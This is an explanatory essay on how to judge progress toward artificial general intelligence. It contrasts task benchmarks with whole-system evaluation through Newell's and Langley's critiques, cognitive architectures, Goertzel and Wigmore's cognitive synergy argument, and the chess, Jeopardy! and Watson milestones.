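# Whole-system capability or task milestones: how to judge progress towards general intelligence in AI

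## What is the difference between testing a task and testing a whole system?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial intelligence (AI) system with roughly the breadth of human cognitive ability, though definitions differ. Some AI researchers have pursued it since the 1950s, but they have never agreed on how to measure their progress. Researchers usually give a system a task, score the result, and compare the score with those of earlier systems or people. This measures skill at the task well, but there is a long-running dispute about whether it also shows how close the system is to general intelligence. The dispute began in psychology before AI researchers took it up.

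### A chess program and a chess teacher

Suppose a chess program receives a position and returns a move. It always beats a woman who plays for her club, teaches beginners and comments on tournament games for an audience.

A task is a job with a result that somebody can judge, such as playing a game of chess. A task benchmark is a fixed set of problems of one kind with a scoring rule, such as five hundred chess positions scored by how often a player finds the best move. Researchers use benchmarks to compare systems. A task milestone is a stated level of success on one task or benchmark that people treat as a mark of progress, such as beating the world chess champion. A specialised system is one built for a single task and unable to do anything else, such as a chess program that can only play chess.

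The woman does three jobs with one mind. During a lesson she notices that a pupil looks lost, remembers the same confusion from last week, works out what the pupil must be getting wrong and sets up an easier position. An integrated system is a single AI system whose perception, memory, reasoning, learning and action work together in this way on many tasks. An ability, such as planning, is a property of a system that observers can't see directly and have to infer from its performance on many tasks. A global milestone is a stated level of ability for a whole system, and the usual example is human-level general intelligence.

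Which of the two is better overall depends on a choice that is easy to overlook. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, writes out the calculation behind most AI scores. For a system π and a set of tasks M, the average performance is

Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)]

where the sum runs over every task μ in M, R is the system's score on that task, E is the expected value (results can vary from one attempt to the next), and p(μ) is the weight of the task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the program scores 1.0 at playing and 0 at teaching and commentary, while the woman scores 0.4, 0.8 and 0.7. With equal weights she wins by 0.63 to 0.33. Put 90% of the weight on playing and split the rest evenly, and the program wins by 0.90 to about 0.44. If the judge looks at each player's worst task instead of the average, which is another standard way to combine results, she wins again by 0.4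 to 0. All three verdicts use the same six scores. A person has to pick the tasks and the weights before there is any verdict on the whole, and no measurement of chess can make that choice.

### Newell's complaint

Allen Newell worked on both AI and psychology at Carnegie-Mellon University. The organiser of a symposium there asked him to comment on all of its papers, which reported experiments on memory, perception and attention. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, Newell (1973) praised the papers warmly but admitted that he could not see what they would add up to.

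In a few minutes he had listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying. He also listed 24 either-or questions that the experiments were supposed to settle, such as nature or nurture, and serial or parallel processing. Then he asked his audience to imagine thirty more years of the same, with another hundred phenomena and another forty oppositions. He doubted that this would make psychology a mature science, because the existing questions never seemed to get settled. One of them was why people who hear different items in each ear find some orders of recall harder than others. An explanation from 1958 had led to hundreds of papers, and the latest issue of *Science* contained yet another explanation, which he was confident would settle nothing. He compared this research to a game of twenty questions with nature, in which psychologists got one yes-or-no answer at a time but the answers did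 not accumulate.

Newell traced the trouble to people doing the same task in different ways, depending on their goals, their knowledge and small details of the set-up. An experimenter who does not know which method a subject used cannot say what the result means. His rule was therefore "Never average over methods", and he warned that breaking it yields garbage or, worse, "spurious regularity". One of the symposium's papers supplied an example, in which David Klahr timed people as they said how many dots they saw in a small group. At one stage of the analysis, each extra dot seemed to add 66 milliseconds. When Klahr excluded the trials with eye movements and looked at a single subject, the figure fell to 25 milliseconds. The first figure had averaged people who took in the dots at a glance with people who looked around.

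Newell was writing about human subjects, but the rule applies quite directly to machines. Two chess programs might each find 80% of the best moves in a benchmark, one by searching millions of continuations and the other by recalling similar positions. You couldn't tell from their equal scores how well either would play if the rules changed.

He offered three remedies, and said that they did not exclude one another.

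- **Complete processing models.** Psychologists should write models that actually perform the experimental task. Many papers had flow diagrams of mental stages, but nobody could run a flow diagram. What they mostly lacked was the control structure, Newell's term for whatever decides which mental operation comes next. Without it, a theorist could always invent one more account of how a subject did the task.
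- **One complex task, analysed fully.** A series of studies should add up to a theory of one substantial piece of behaviour. Newell suggested chess as a "super-task", because it draws on search, perception, memory, planning and several kinds of learning. He granted that plenty of mental life has little to do with chess, and replied that no task is universal. He knew of no complete example. The nearest was a thesis on mental multiplication, whose author measured the half-dozen quantities in the model through separate small experiments instead of adjusting them until the model fitted.
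- **One program for many tasks.** Researchers could keep their many small experiments, provided that a single system read the instructions for each one and carried it out. A variant was to build one program that could sit a standard intelligence test.

Newell objected to accumulating results that no single model had to explain together. His third remedy therefore keeps the small tasks but requires one system to account for all of them. People who cite him against benchmarks tend to leave this out.

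They also tend to leave out that in 1973 he thought AI was largely free of the problem he was complaining about. He told the symposium that in AI "we have the ingredients of accumulation". He said Terry Winograd's language program was a real advance on earlier ones, robots were improving, and new programs kept doing everything their predecessors did and more.

Newell spent much of his later career on the third remedy. He developed a general problem-solving system called Soar and worked on it until he died in 1992, according to Mind Hacks' *You can’t play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015).

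### Langley turns the complaint on AI

In 2006 Pat Langley, a computer scientist then at Stanford, wrote in *Cognitive Architectures and General Intelligent Systems* that Newell's remark about psychology had become "an equally valid criticism of the fragmented nature of AI research". Langley argued that the field had set out to combine many abilities in one system but had since split into subfields. Researchers in computer vision, planning and computational linguistics each improved a component and seldom asked how it would work with the others, while those in machine learning studied idealised tasks such as classification. Langley admitted that the split had brought progress within each subfield and many working applications. But he objected that the applications had a "niche" flavour, and that a household robot or a tutor as good as a human one would need the components to work together.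 He wanted researchers to judge systems on generality and flexibility across the range of tasks that people handle.

Langley made the case again at a symposium in November 2011 and in a 2012 essay, "The Cognitive Systems Paradigm". In the essay, quoted in Nirenburg and Clark (2017), *Editorial Introduction to the Special Articles in the Winter Issue*, he argued that mainstream AI had "largely abandoned" the goal of understanding the mind, and that those who still pursued it needed a new name, cognitive systems. An attendee's account of the symposium, EIS Blog's *Report on the AAAI Fall Symposium on Advances in Cognitive Systems*, lists four reasons Langley gave for the drift: faster computers let "dumb methods" succeed on limited problems, narrow products made money, researchers envied theorems, and quantitative metrics drew people into small improvements on well-established problems. The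 last reason is striking because Langley had pressed the field to do more performance testing in a 1988 editorial in the journal *Machine Learning*.

This was a minority movement. *Reports of the AAAI 2011 Fall Symposia* (2012) lists 50 papers and a little over 75 people at the symposium. The symposium also did not settle how to evaluate complete systems. The attendee who wrote the blog report had built an agent that plays the video game StarCraft, and noted that builders of complete systems had to go beyond standard problem sets but could no longer just show a system working on something new. For the time being, the plan was to test the agent against human players, which tests only one task.

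The movement's alternative to better components was the cognitive architecture. Langley, Laird and Rogers (2009), in *Cognitive architectures*, define it as the part of an intelligent system that stays constant over time and across domains: its memories, the form in which it stores knowledge, and the processes that use and change that knowledge. They compare the architecture to a building and the knowledge to its furniture, which the owners can replace while the rooms and roof stay the same. Three architectures come up most often.

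Soar treats every task as an attempt to reach a goal. In each cycle it proposes possible steps, selects one and applies it. When it does not know enough to select a step, it reaches an impasse and sets itself a new goal of resolving it. Once it has resolved the impasse, it stores the result as a rule so that it can act at once in similar situations. For example, a Soar chess player that could not choose between two moves would look ahead, choose one, and keep a rule for the next time.

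ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson developed, is mainly a model of human thought. Separate modules handle vision, movement, goals and stored facts, and if-then rules coordinate them. When several rules fit, ACT-R scores each one by multiplying the value of the goal by the estimated chance of success, then subtracting the expected cost. It adds random noise to the scores and uses the rule with the highest result. Its users check it against human reaction times and error rates.

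ICARUS, Langley's own architecture, starts from perception and action. It stores concepts (ways to recognise a situation) separately from skills (ways to reach a goal). When no skill fits, it works backwards from the goal and saves the solution as a new skill. Langley's group used ICARUS, with 70 concepts and 41 skills, to deliver packages in a simulated city.

Researchers hoped that one fixed set of mechanisms, shared by every task, would provide what a collection of separate modules lacks. In ICARUS, for example, the problem solver uses the inference module to detect when it has reached a goal, and the learning module builds on what the problem solver found. Langley (2017), in *Progress and Challenges in Research on Cognitive Architectures*, warned that without this kind of research AI might produce only "idiot savants" that beat people in narrow areas.

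The Soar architecture ran simulated fighter pilots in large military training exercises, and ACT-R played a central part in tutoring software that many schools adopted. But the pilot and the tutor were separate programs built on different architectures, and even two agents built on Soar share only the architecture. People had to supply the knowledge each one needed for its domain. Langley and colleagues account for this in their proposed criteria for judging an architecture. Generality is the range of environments in which systems built on the architecture behave intelligently, versatility is how little effort it takes to build those systems, and taskability is how many different tasks the architecture can carry out on command. Of these, taskability comes closest to what the chess teacher has, and a tester would still have to measure it by setting tasks.

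They also acknowledge that claims that the modules help one another are "difficult to test empirically", and that even qualitative arguments for such benefits were rare. This was a weakness in the case for whole systems in 2009, because its best-informed advocates had a plausible design principle but very little measurement to support it. Their survey left out neural networks on the ground that these had not shown the breadth of an architecture. That was a fair reading at the time, but the general-purpose language models of the 2020s came out of neural-network research.

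In *The Newell Test for a theory of cognition*, Anderson and Lebiere (2003) tried to grade whole theories of mind. They condensed Newell's lists of requirements into twelve criteria, including flexible behaviour, real-time performance, natural language and learning, and used them to identify the strengths and weaknesses of ACT-R and an older style of neural network. ACT-R's own developers did the grading, and although they reported its gaps, the results of such a test depend heavily on who grades it.

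### Tasks and abilities

José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, gave the dispute its clearest vocabulary. Hernández-Orallo starts from two definitions of AI. John McCarthy called it the science and engineering of making intelligent machines. Marvin Minsky called it the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. The two sound alike, but a machine can satisfy Minsky's definition without any intelligence of its own, because its programmers may have supplied all of it. Hernández-Orallo suggests that it was really the research team behind Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, that beat Garry Kasparov. (Chess had once looked like a sign of general intelligence.)

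Task-oriented evaluation measures how well a system does a particular job. Hernández-Orallo thinks it is the right approach for specialised systems. A hospital buying software to read X-rays, for example, needs to know how well the software reads X-rays. Ability-oriented evaluation is for systems that must handle tasks nobody prepared them for. It measures properties, such as reasoning or learning, that help across a range of tasks. Such an ability is necessary for those tasks but not sufficient, as when a driver needs spatial ability but also needs other things.

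Adding more tasks to a test does not by itself make it a test of a whole system. Hernández-Orallo imagines a robot that looks at the table, sees either a chessboard or a hand of bridge, and switches to the matching program. Such a "big-switch" machine could score well on every game its makers had programmed and still be helpless at the next one. Competitions in automated planning cover many problems and seem to test an ability, but the organisers have already decided that each situation calls for planning, so the entrants never have to work out what a situation calls for, as the chess teacher does throughout a lesson.

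Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. A set of chess puzzles may have high construct validity as a test of chess tactics but very little as a test of general planning.

Hernández-Orallo conceded that ability-oriented evaluation was at a very early stage in AI, partly because there had been few general systems to try it on. He later proposed a list of 14 abilities for describing AI systems in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter for the OECD. Meertens, Lee and Deroy still use the distinction between tasks and abilities in *Just aware enough* (2026). They want to compare systems as different as drone swarms and language models, and they ask for tests that predict performance on specific tasks and also support conclusions about abilities. Few people on either side would object to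 that aim, but the two sides disagree about how much task scores help to achieve it.

On one view, success on a task is weak evidence about the system as a whole. A specialised program can reach the same score without the ability that a person would need, and a "big switch" that selects a specialised program for each task can do so on many tasks. This view gains support whenever a system passes a celebrated milestone but can do little else. Some who hold it also propose the cognitive synergy hypothesis, which holds that the components of general intelligence depend on one another and work badly until most of them are in place. The opposing view is that scores on enough varied tasks are good evidence about general ability, and the only evidence precise enough to use. This view gains support if scores on unrelated tasks rise and fall together, and if they predict how a system will do on work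 that nobody built or trained it for.

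## Why might a partly built general intelligence score worse than a specialised program?

The cognitive synergy hypothesis comes from Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped organise AGI as a field in the 2000s. His project, OpenCog, combines several kinds of memory and learning in one system. Goertzel (2008) wrote that it would not be so hard to tell when somebody had built a human-level AGI, but that judging incremental progress was "a much subtler matter". He was still looking for the right test then, and one of his proposals was a set of online school tests.

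In 2011, Goertzel and Jared Wigmore, who both worked on OpenCog, suggested that the right test might not exist. Their paper, *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, argues that a half-finished general intelligence would probably lose to a specialised program on any task a tester chose. If so, low scores are weak evidence of whether a project is on course. This is the boldest case against task milestones because it places the problem in general intelligence itself, so better test design would not help.

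### Why nobody had a halfway test

Tests for a finished AGI are easy to propose. In the Turing test, a machine has to convince judges in a text chat that it is human. Another test does the same by video, and a third requires a robot to get through university under the same rules as human students. Researchers disagree about which test is best, but they broadly agree that such goals make sense. They have no comparable tests for a system that is 25%, 50% or 75% of the way to AGI.

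Researchers have proposed several tests of progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the Wozniak coffee test, a robot enters an average American house, finds the coffee and the machine, works out what the buttons do and makes a cup. Other tests ask a system to answer questions about a story, pass the elementary school reading curriculum, or learn an arbitrary video game by playing it. Goertzel and Wigmore noticed that each test divides AGI researchers in the same way. Some are sure that only a system well on the way to AGI could pass, while others expect that a specialised program could too. The only way to find out would be for many people to spend a long time trying very hard to pass the tests with specialised programs.

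A reader, Josh Jordan, suggested the Hutter Prize, a contest in text compression. Goertzel replied that entrants could make small gains by tweaking existing compressors, and that a human-like mind attached to a compressor would do extremely well. But he couldn't see how the prize would rank anything in between. He thought the small gains, which come from better probabilistic modelling of text, wouldn't lead to anything interesting.

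Later developments have weakened that reply. A text compressor works by predicting what comes next, and large language models, which handle a far wider range of tasks than any program of 2011, were developed by training systems to predict the next word. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that next-word prediction is special because doing it well takes a great deal of knowledge about the world. This doesn't refute Goertzel, because he doesn't accept that language models are AGI. But anyone tracking text-prediction scores since 2011 would have been following something important, and Goertzel's argument would have led them to discount it.

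### The argument step by step

Goertzel and Wigmore start from the idea that a small change in how a complex system is built can greatly change what it does. They call a property of a whole system "tricky" if it depends sensitively on such details, and they suggest that general intelligence is tricky whenever computing resources are limited. There could be many reasons for this, and they develop one, cognitive synergy.

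1. Human-level AGI depends on several components that work together, such as different kinds of memory that each have their own learning process.
2. A system that lacks some of them works badly. Suppose that there are ten. With all ten the system reaches human level, with eight it is badly impaired, and with six or seven it can hardly do anything.
3. For any given task, some program is much simpler than any six of those components and does the task much better than the six would. This is the premise that turns cognitive synergy into "tricky cognitive synergy".
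4. So a specialised program will pass any intermediate test more easily than a partly built general intelligence will.

They use the number ten only as an illustration, and they say no AGI theorist has really drawn up such a list. There may be many routes to AGI, and one might need seven components and fail with five. A system might even have no separable parts, only quantities that vary continuously. They expect the same pattern in all these cases.

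They offer two reasons why the third step might be true. Components for an integrated system may be harder to build than components for a simple one, and they may have to be more complicated, because each must handle requests from many others as well as its own problems. They say this matches their experience with OpenCog, where fitting a process tightly into the system usually took more work than preparing a similar process to run alone.

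The authors advise AGI developers not to worry much about producing impressive intermediate results. Two thirds of a human brain may not be much use, they say, and the same may be true of two thirds of an AGI. Weak results therefore need not mean that a project is on the wrong path, and comparing it with specialised programs may be badly misleading. The authors say they "haven't proved anything" and claim only to have a plausible explanation of why good intermediate tests have been so hard to find.

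### What ten components do to a score

A little arithmetic makes the argument easier to judge. The numbers below are an illustration and don't come from Goertzel and Wigmore.

Suppose a task needs ten components, each of which works with probability p, independently of the others. The system completes the task only if all ten work, so its chance of success is p¹⁰. Another system's score might instead be the average of its components' scores.

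| Chance that each component works (p) | Score if the task needs all ten (p¹⁰) | Score if the ten simply average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

A specialised program that does the task half the time stays ahead of the ten-component system until p, the success rate of each component, passes about 0.93. Raising every component from 0.5 to 0.8 might take years of good engineering but would only lift the system's score from almost zero to 11%. Raising them from 0.9 to 0.99 would add 55 percentage points. A funder who saw only the scores would see a long period of failure followed by sudden success, although the components had been improving throughout.

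Improving a single component also affects the two systems differently. If all ten components score 0.5 and one rises to 0.6, the averaging system goes from 0.50 to 0.51. The other system goes from 0.0010 to 0.0012, and a tester would need hundreds of thousands of trials to detect the change.

The same arithmetic can reproduce the pattern described in the paper. Suppose each missing component is replaced with a makeshift substitute that works 30% of the time. A system with eight perfect components and two substitutes then succeeds on 9% of tasks, and one with six perfect components and four substitutes succeeds on less than 1%.

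Which of the two pictures is more accurate probably depends on the task. If each component works with probability p = 0.8, a task that needs three components succeeds 51% of the time, while one that needs ten succeeds 11% of the time. A tester who sets both kinds of task will see progress on the three-component tasks well before the ten-component ones.

The analogy with the human brain fits both pictures. Musser notes that people with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words and still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. They have lost a large part of the system, but much of what remains works well. Planning looks more like the ten-component system. Tom Michael, who works in neuropsychological assessment, pointed out in a comment on the 2011 post that planning relies on many processes at once. Psychologists can measure reliably that a patient plans badly, but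 they find it very hard to tell which of those processes the injury has damaged.

The calculation also favours Goertzel and Wigmore because it treats every component as necessary but leaves out the ways components can help one another. If reasoning can sometimes fill a gap in memory, the system's success rate will be higher than p¹⁰. Synergy therefore makes a partial system more fragile when its components need one another, but more robust when they can help one another. The 2011 argument relies almost entirely on the fragility.

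### What the "tricky" premise adds

Cognitive synergy alone isn't enough to establish the conclusion. Suppose that synergy is real and that making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen takes nearly all of the ten components, with no shortcut. The coffee test would then be an excellent milestone, because you could trust a pass. But you couldn't use it to judge a system that was halfway there, since that system would score close to zero.

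The tricky premise removes that possibility by asserting that there is a shortcut for every task. The conclusion then follows immediately, because it is little more than the premise with "test" in place of "task". The argument therefore depends entirely on the paper's two reasons for the premise. Those reasons make it likely that a specialised program is the easier way to do many tasks, but they don't show that this holds for every task, and the only evidence for them is the authors' work on one system.

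A general system can also make progress while still losing to a specialised program. Suppose a general system scores 20% on a reading test one year and 45% the next, while a specialised program scores 60% in both years. The general system loses both times, but the test still records a large improvement. However, because a specialised program can score 60%, you can't tell from that score alone whether an unfamiliar system is general or specialised.

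When an anonymous reader objected that a developer could track an AGI's progress by applying it to narrow problems, Goertzel agreed that people working within one approach can measure their progress if they have confidence in that approach. He thought it was hard to find a measure based purely on accomplishments, which would require no knowledge of how the system works inside and no belief in its design. This claim is narrower than the post's title suggests, and it applies much more to funders, rivals and the public than to the developers.

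The obvious remedy is to use many tasks. Russell Wallace proposed a compound test on an AGI mailing list, and AI laboratories have since taken up the idea. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI*, for example, calls for a broad suite of cognitive tasks with held-out test sets. Goertzel had two objections. First, the top-scoring system would depend on how the tasks were weighted, as Hernández-Orallo's formula also implies. Second, a "grab-bag of specialized programs" would match a general system's average score until the general system was rather advanced. He added that scores on verbal analogies correlate with many useful abilities in people but did not in the AI programs of the time, which raises the question of whether machines' scores on different tasks are correlated.

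Like Hernández-Orallo's "big-switch" machine, though, a grab-bag is useless for tasks that its makers did not foresee, so the tricky premise doesn't help an entrant who doesn't yet know the tasks. Goertzel saw this too. In the same discussion, within days of a post he co-wrote about why intermediate tests might be impossible, he described a test in which several systems receive a varied set of unannounced tasks and the testers watch them learn. He thought that this might defeat specialised programs and collections of them, and he considered it promising, if complicated.

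He also predicted that most AGI programs would score very poorly until they reached a critical level of internal completeness, which he called the "AGI Sputnik Moment". Their scores would then jump sharply and improve steadily after that.

### Richard Loosemore's two suggestions

Richard Loosemore, who had already argued that AGI was a complex-systems problem, extended the idea of trickiness in his comments under Goertzel and Wigmore's post. He asked readers to imagine one space whose points are complete sets of design choices and another whose points are the resulting behaviours. Engineers would like the relation between the two to be smooth, so that they could make a system slightly better by changing its design slightly. If general intelligence is tricky, the relation is rough. A small design change can wreck the behaviour, and even a slight improvement may require a huge redesign that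 nobody can find.

Loosemore expected this roughness inside each component as well as between components. A team could tune its system for months and get stuck without knowing why, because no series of small changes led from its design to a better one. He proposed staying close to the design of the human mind, reasoning that evolution had found a workable region by trial and error, so designs near ours should respond more smoothly to tuning. Goertzel agreed that most of OpenCog's modules were tricky internally too, but he was more hopeful that careful analysis would produce a working design that needed only tuning.

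This argument concerns building AGI and bears on measurement only indirectly. If the relation is as rough as Loosemore feared, even good scores are a poor guide to how much work a project has left. A system that scores 60% might be one adjustment away from 90%, or it might need a new design.

He also suggested that tests should consider how a system acquired its skills. If somebody claimed to have a system that could make coffee in a strange house, he would be interested only if that same system could show a history of learning skills up to and including that one. A program written for the coffee test would have no such history. Goertzel called this suggestion sensible but said that people could game it too, by programming in the finished skill, revealing it a little at a time, and calling the result a model of child development.

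The objection is fair if the testers only watch, but much weaker if they also do the teaching. A program with a hidden routine for making coffee can appear to learn the task, but it can't fake learning a card game that the tester invented that morning. Loosemore's test then becomes much the same as the test with unannounced tasks that Goertzel himself thought promising.

### Can any result count against the argument?

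An AGI project that is two thirds complete and one that will never work could both score poorly. If the argument holds, nobody outside the projects can tell them apart, and the people running the hopeless one can cite the argument in good faith until their funding runs out.

Goertzel and Wigmore anticipate the suspicion that they want to avoid testing their software, and they deny it. They say that as engineers they would love a rigorous way to measure partial progress, both for their own benefit and to convince sceptics and funders. Goertzel's other work supports this. He co-wrote *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), a roadmap that adopts a pragmatic goal for measuring progress. *A cognitive API and its application to AGI intelligence assessment* (Goertzel and Yu, 2014) then proposed a measure called the APIQ, which rates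 a system by how well it answers standard queries that cover the main aspects of human-like intelligence. In the same year, his survey of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2014), still described metrics for partial progress as "more controversial and problematic" than tests of a finished AGI.

Even if the argument is made in good faith, the worry remains about what it allows people to conclude. Suppose, in another invented example, that one AGI project in ten is on the right path, and that weak results appear at the halfway point in 95% of those projects and 99% of the rest. A funder who sees weak results should lower the chance that a project is on the right path from 10% to about 9.6%. So Goertzel and Wigmore may be right that weak results are hardly evidence against a project, but they aren't evidence for it either, and the project will still probably fail.

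The argument also sets no deadline. Around 2007, Goertzel gave talks titled "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try". When Liron Shapira asked him about the date in the interview *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he answered that humanity had not really tried. Shapira granted the point, and much more money did go into AI later, but a forecast with that condition is hard to prove wrong.

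It would be too harsh to call the whole argument untestable, because parts of it do make predictions.

- If synergy works as the authors describe, then removing two components out of ten from a working system should cripple it. Engineers can try this on any system with parts that they can switch off.
- The tricky premise covers every task. One clear case of an incomplete general system beating the best specialised program would show that it is false as stated.
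- The "Sputnik" prediction says that scores on unannounced tasks should stay low and then jump. Something close to the right test now exists: ARC-AGI-3 puts systems into unfamiliar environments without instructions, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard software, and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests.

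Nobody can test the advice that a particular project should carry on, because you would need to know how many of the components it already has, and the argument gives no way to count them.

### The formal model of 2017

Goertzel and Wigmore hoped that a future science of AGI would contain theorems on these questions. Goertzel took a step in that direction with a mathematical model of cognitive synergy. He drafted it in 2017, and *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (Goertzel, 2018) is the October 2018 version.

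The central idea is "stuckness". A system contains several cognitive processes, such as logical inference and evolutionary learning. Each has a controller that looks through the system's history for a next step that would serve its goals. For every pattern P that the process might bring about, the controller multiplies four numbers: how far P tends to go with success, how much evidence supports that estimate, how likely the process is to bring P about, and how confident the controller is of that likelihood. The best product is the process's confidence, and stuckness is what remains:

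stuck = 1 − max over P of (g · c · e · c′)

With invented values of 0.8, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 for the best available pattern, confidence is about 0.32 and stuckness about 0.68. Two processes have more synergy the more often exactly one of them is stuck, because the other can then help. To calculate an index of synergy, Goertzel sorts these situations into bands by degree of stuckness and takes a weighted average of their probabilities.

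How much one process can help another depends on how easily they can translate each other's work. Goertzel gives the example of a system that has stored the fact that Bob is nice and must work out whether he is helpful. Inference alone may take a lot of computation. Translating the problem into the terms of evolutionary learning, solving it there and translating the answer back may take less. He conjectures that synergy is greatest between processes that can translate each other's half-finished work with little computation but are not so alike that they fail in the same places.

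The model defines cognitive synergy in a way that engineers could in principle apply to the records of a real system. The 2011 post had no such definition. The model contains three conjectures, no theorem and no measurements. Goertzel calls his application of it to OpenCog "hand-wavy", and says that the synergy between one pair of processes seems clear but that nobody has yet studied it systematically. The model doesn't include the tricky premise or any comparison with specialised programs, so it can't show that a partly built general intelligence would score worse than a specialised program.

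A high score on the index also does not imply that partial systems collapse. Suppose that, of a hundred separate problems, process A is stuck on fifty and process B on the other fifty. Their synergy is as high as this definition allows, yet A alone still solves half of the problems, which is close to the averaging picture. But if a task has ten steps, each equally likely to need A or B, A alone finishes it only about once in a thousand attempts. The same two processes can therefore produce either result, depending on how many steps in a row a task requires.

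In *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, a paper from the same period, Goertzel and Monroe cite the 2011 idea in a much weaker form. They say that a highly synergetic set of ten processes may contain no highly synergetic set of five. That is quite believable, but we can't infer from it whether a specialised program would do better.

### Goertzel's view since 2025

Goertzel still thinks that AGI will come from integrating different components. In early 2026 he wrote in Electronic Specifier's *Nine predictions for AI in 2026, from the father of AGI* that AGI could arrive that year but probably wouldn't, and that scaling up language models was unlikely to deliver it. In the interview with Shapira he predicted AGI by 2029, give or take a few years, and said that nobody had foreseen the pattern in which AI software reached human-level abilities. Language models write essays,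 do mathematics and control robots "in their own erratic way", but he finds them poor at several kinds of memory, at creativity and at connecting their reasoning to reality, and they don't keep learning after training as a brain does. He would use one as a "knowledge oracle" that plugs into the main loop of a larger system. After trying GPT-6 Astra, he told Musser that it was faster than he was but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark.

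He also told Shapira that AI companies already combine language models with other components, though he thinks they don't go far enough. Developers give language models external memory and connect them to code interpreters and proof checkers for programming and mathematics. He pointed to about 600,000 lines of leaked code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as a sign of how much engineering surrounds the model.

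These examples support the claim that components help one another, but count against the claim that a system is nearly useless until most of its components are in place. Language models were useful before they had memory stores or proof checkers, and each addition improved a system that already worked. By Goertzel's account, the extended models still lack important parts, yet general-purpose models have overtaken specialised programs on several tasks, which contradicts the tricky premise as he and Wigmore stated it.

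He could answer that his premise applied only to fragments of an integrated design, and that a language model is not such a fragment. A half-built OpenCog might still lose to a specialised program at everything. But the 2011 post claimed that the difficulty of measuring partial progress was "intrinsic to the subject matter", and if he gave this answer, the difficulty would be intrinsic only to one way of building AGI.

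## What happened when one task was taken as a sign of general intelligence?

Several times since 1950, people have picked out a task that seemed to need general intelligence, and engineers have then built a machine that could do it. These cases help show how much a score on one task means. The four best-known tasks are chess, the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the Turing test and a series of puzzles called ARC-AGI.

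### Chess

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any programs that could beat everyone at chess would be more than chess programs. "They will be programs of general intelligence", he wrote, and one of them might turn down a game because it was bored and would rather talk about poetry.

Hofstadter had evidence for this. In the mid-1970s, the best chess programs played like good amateurs. Experiments showed that expert players rely on quickly recognising a position as one of a familiar kind, which calls for a familiar kind of strategy. Hofstadter's friend Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and chess champion, argued that programs without this general ability to recognise abstract patterns would never match the best humans. The evidence about people was sound, but it didn't show that a machine would have to play the same way.

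IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997. Its special chess chips examined about 200 million positions a second. It followed lines of play many moves deep and scored the position at the end of each line with a formula that its engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters. It chose the move that left it best off if Kasparov replied as well as possible.

After Kasparov won an earlier match against Deep Blue, the computer scientist Ernest Davis reread Hofstadter's book. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, he pointed out that Deep Blue could not answer the question "What is checkmate?" or work out whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. He considered Hofstadter's prediction thoroughly disproved. But he thought Hofstadter was right on a deeper point, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and working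 out where the machine was weak. Davis added that this power of abstraction would still matter even if the next program overcame it at chess, as it later did.

At a meeting with Google engineers in 2014, Hofstadter admitted that he had been "dead wrong" about chess. He concluded from Deep Blue that chess is "more mechanical than we had realized", not that the machine was intelligent.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had hoped that chess would be a convenient place to study how thinking works. In a 1989 talk, *The Fruitfly on the Fly*, he called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, a phrase he credited to Alexander Kronrod. Geneticists study fruit flies because they are cheap to feed and produce a new generation in two weeks, not because anyone wants better fruit flies. McCarthy complained that the people who built chess programs were mostly sportsmen and businessmen, who had little reason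 to publish papers explaining how they got their results.

McCarthy gave an example of what chess programs were missing. In one endgame, White wins by walking the king around a wall of pawns and capturing one from behind. The programs of 1989 found this in three to twenty seconds by brute force. A person notices that Black's king must stay within a set of eight squares to stop another pawn from queening, so White can carry out the plan without working out Black's exact moves. If White's king starts further away, the capture takes 14 moves instead of 10, but the problem is no harder for a person. McCarthy wanted programs that could reason like this about a whole class of moves at once. Playing strength was easy to measure and kept rising, but it was a poor measure of this kind of reasoning.

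### *Jeopardy!*

IBM chose *Jeopardy!* as a successor to chess because the quiz show seemed to require a broad understanding of language. Unlike chess, which has a few fixed rules, *Jeopardy!* has clues that can be about anything and often contain a pun or an allusion. Contestants also have to judge within seconds whether they know the answer, because a wrong one costs them money. In February 2011 IBM's Watson system beat two of the show's greatest champions, finishing with $77,147 to Ken Jennings's $24,000 and Brad Rutter's $21,600.

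Watson first analysed the clue to determine what type of thing the answer should be, such as a person or a city. It then searched a large store of text for candidate answers, often finding hundreds. Many separate scoring programs checked each candidate against the evidence, for instance by comparing dates or places. A statistical model that IBM had trained on old clues combined these scores into one estimate of confidence, and Watson pressed the buzzer if the estimate was high enough. The show's format helped a great deal, because nearly every answer is also the title of a Wikipedia article. Watson still made visible mistakes. When a clue in the category "U.S. Cities" described a city by its airports, it answered "Toronto", which is in Canada.

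IBM then tried to move Watson into medicine. Its researchers had to load medical texts, retrain the system on medical questions and write new components for medical concepts. A project with the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston was supposed to advise doctors on treatment. It cost more than $62 million, according to a University of Texas audit, and the hospital shelved it without using it on patients. Some of the trouble had little to do with AI, since the hospital changed its records system during the project. IBM sold most of its health data business in 2022.

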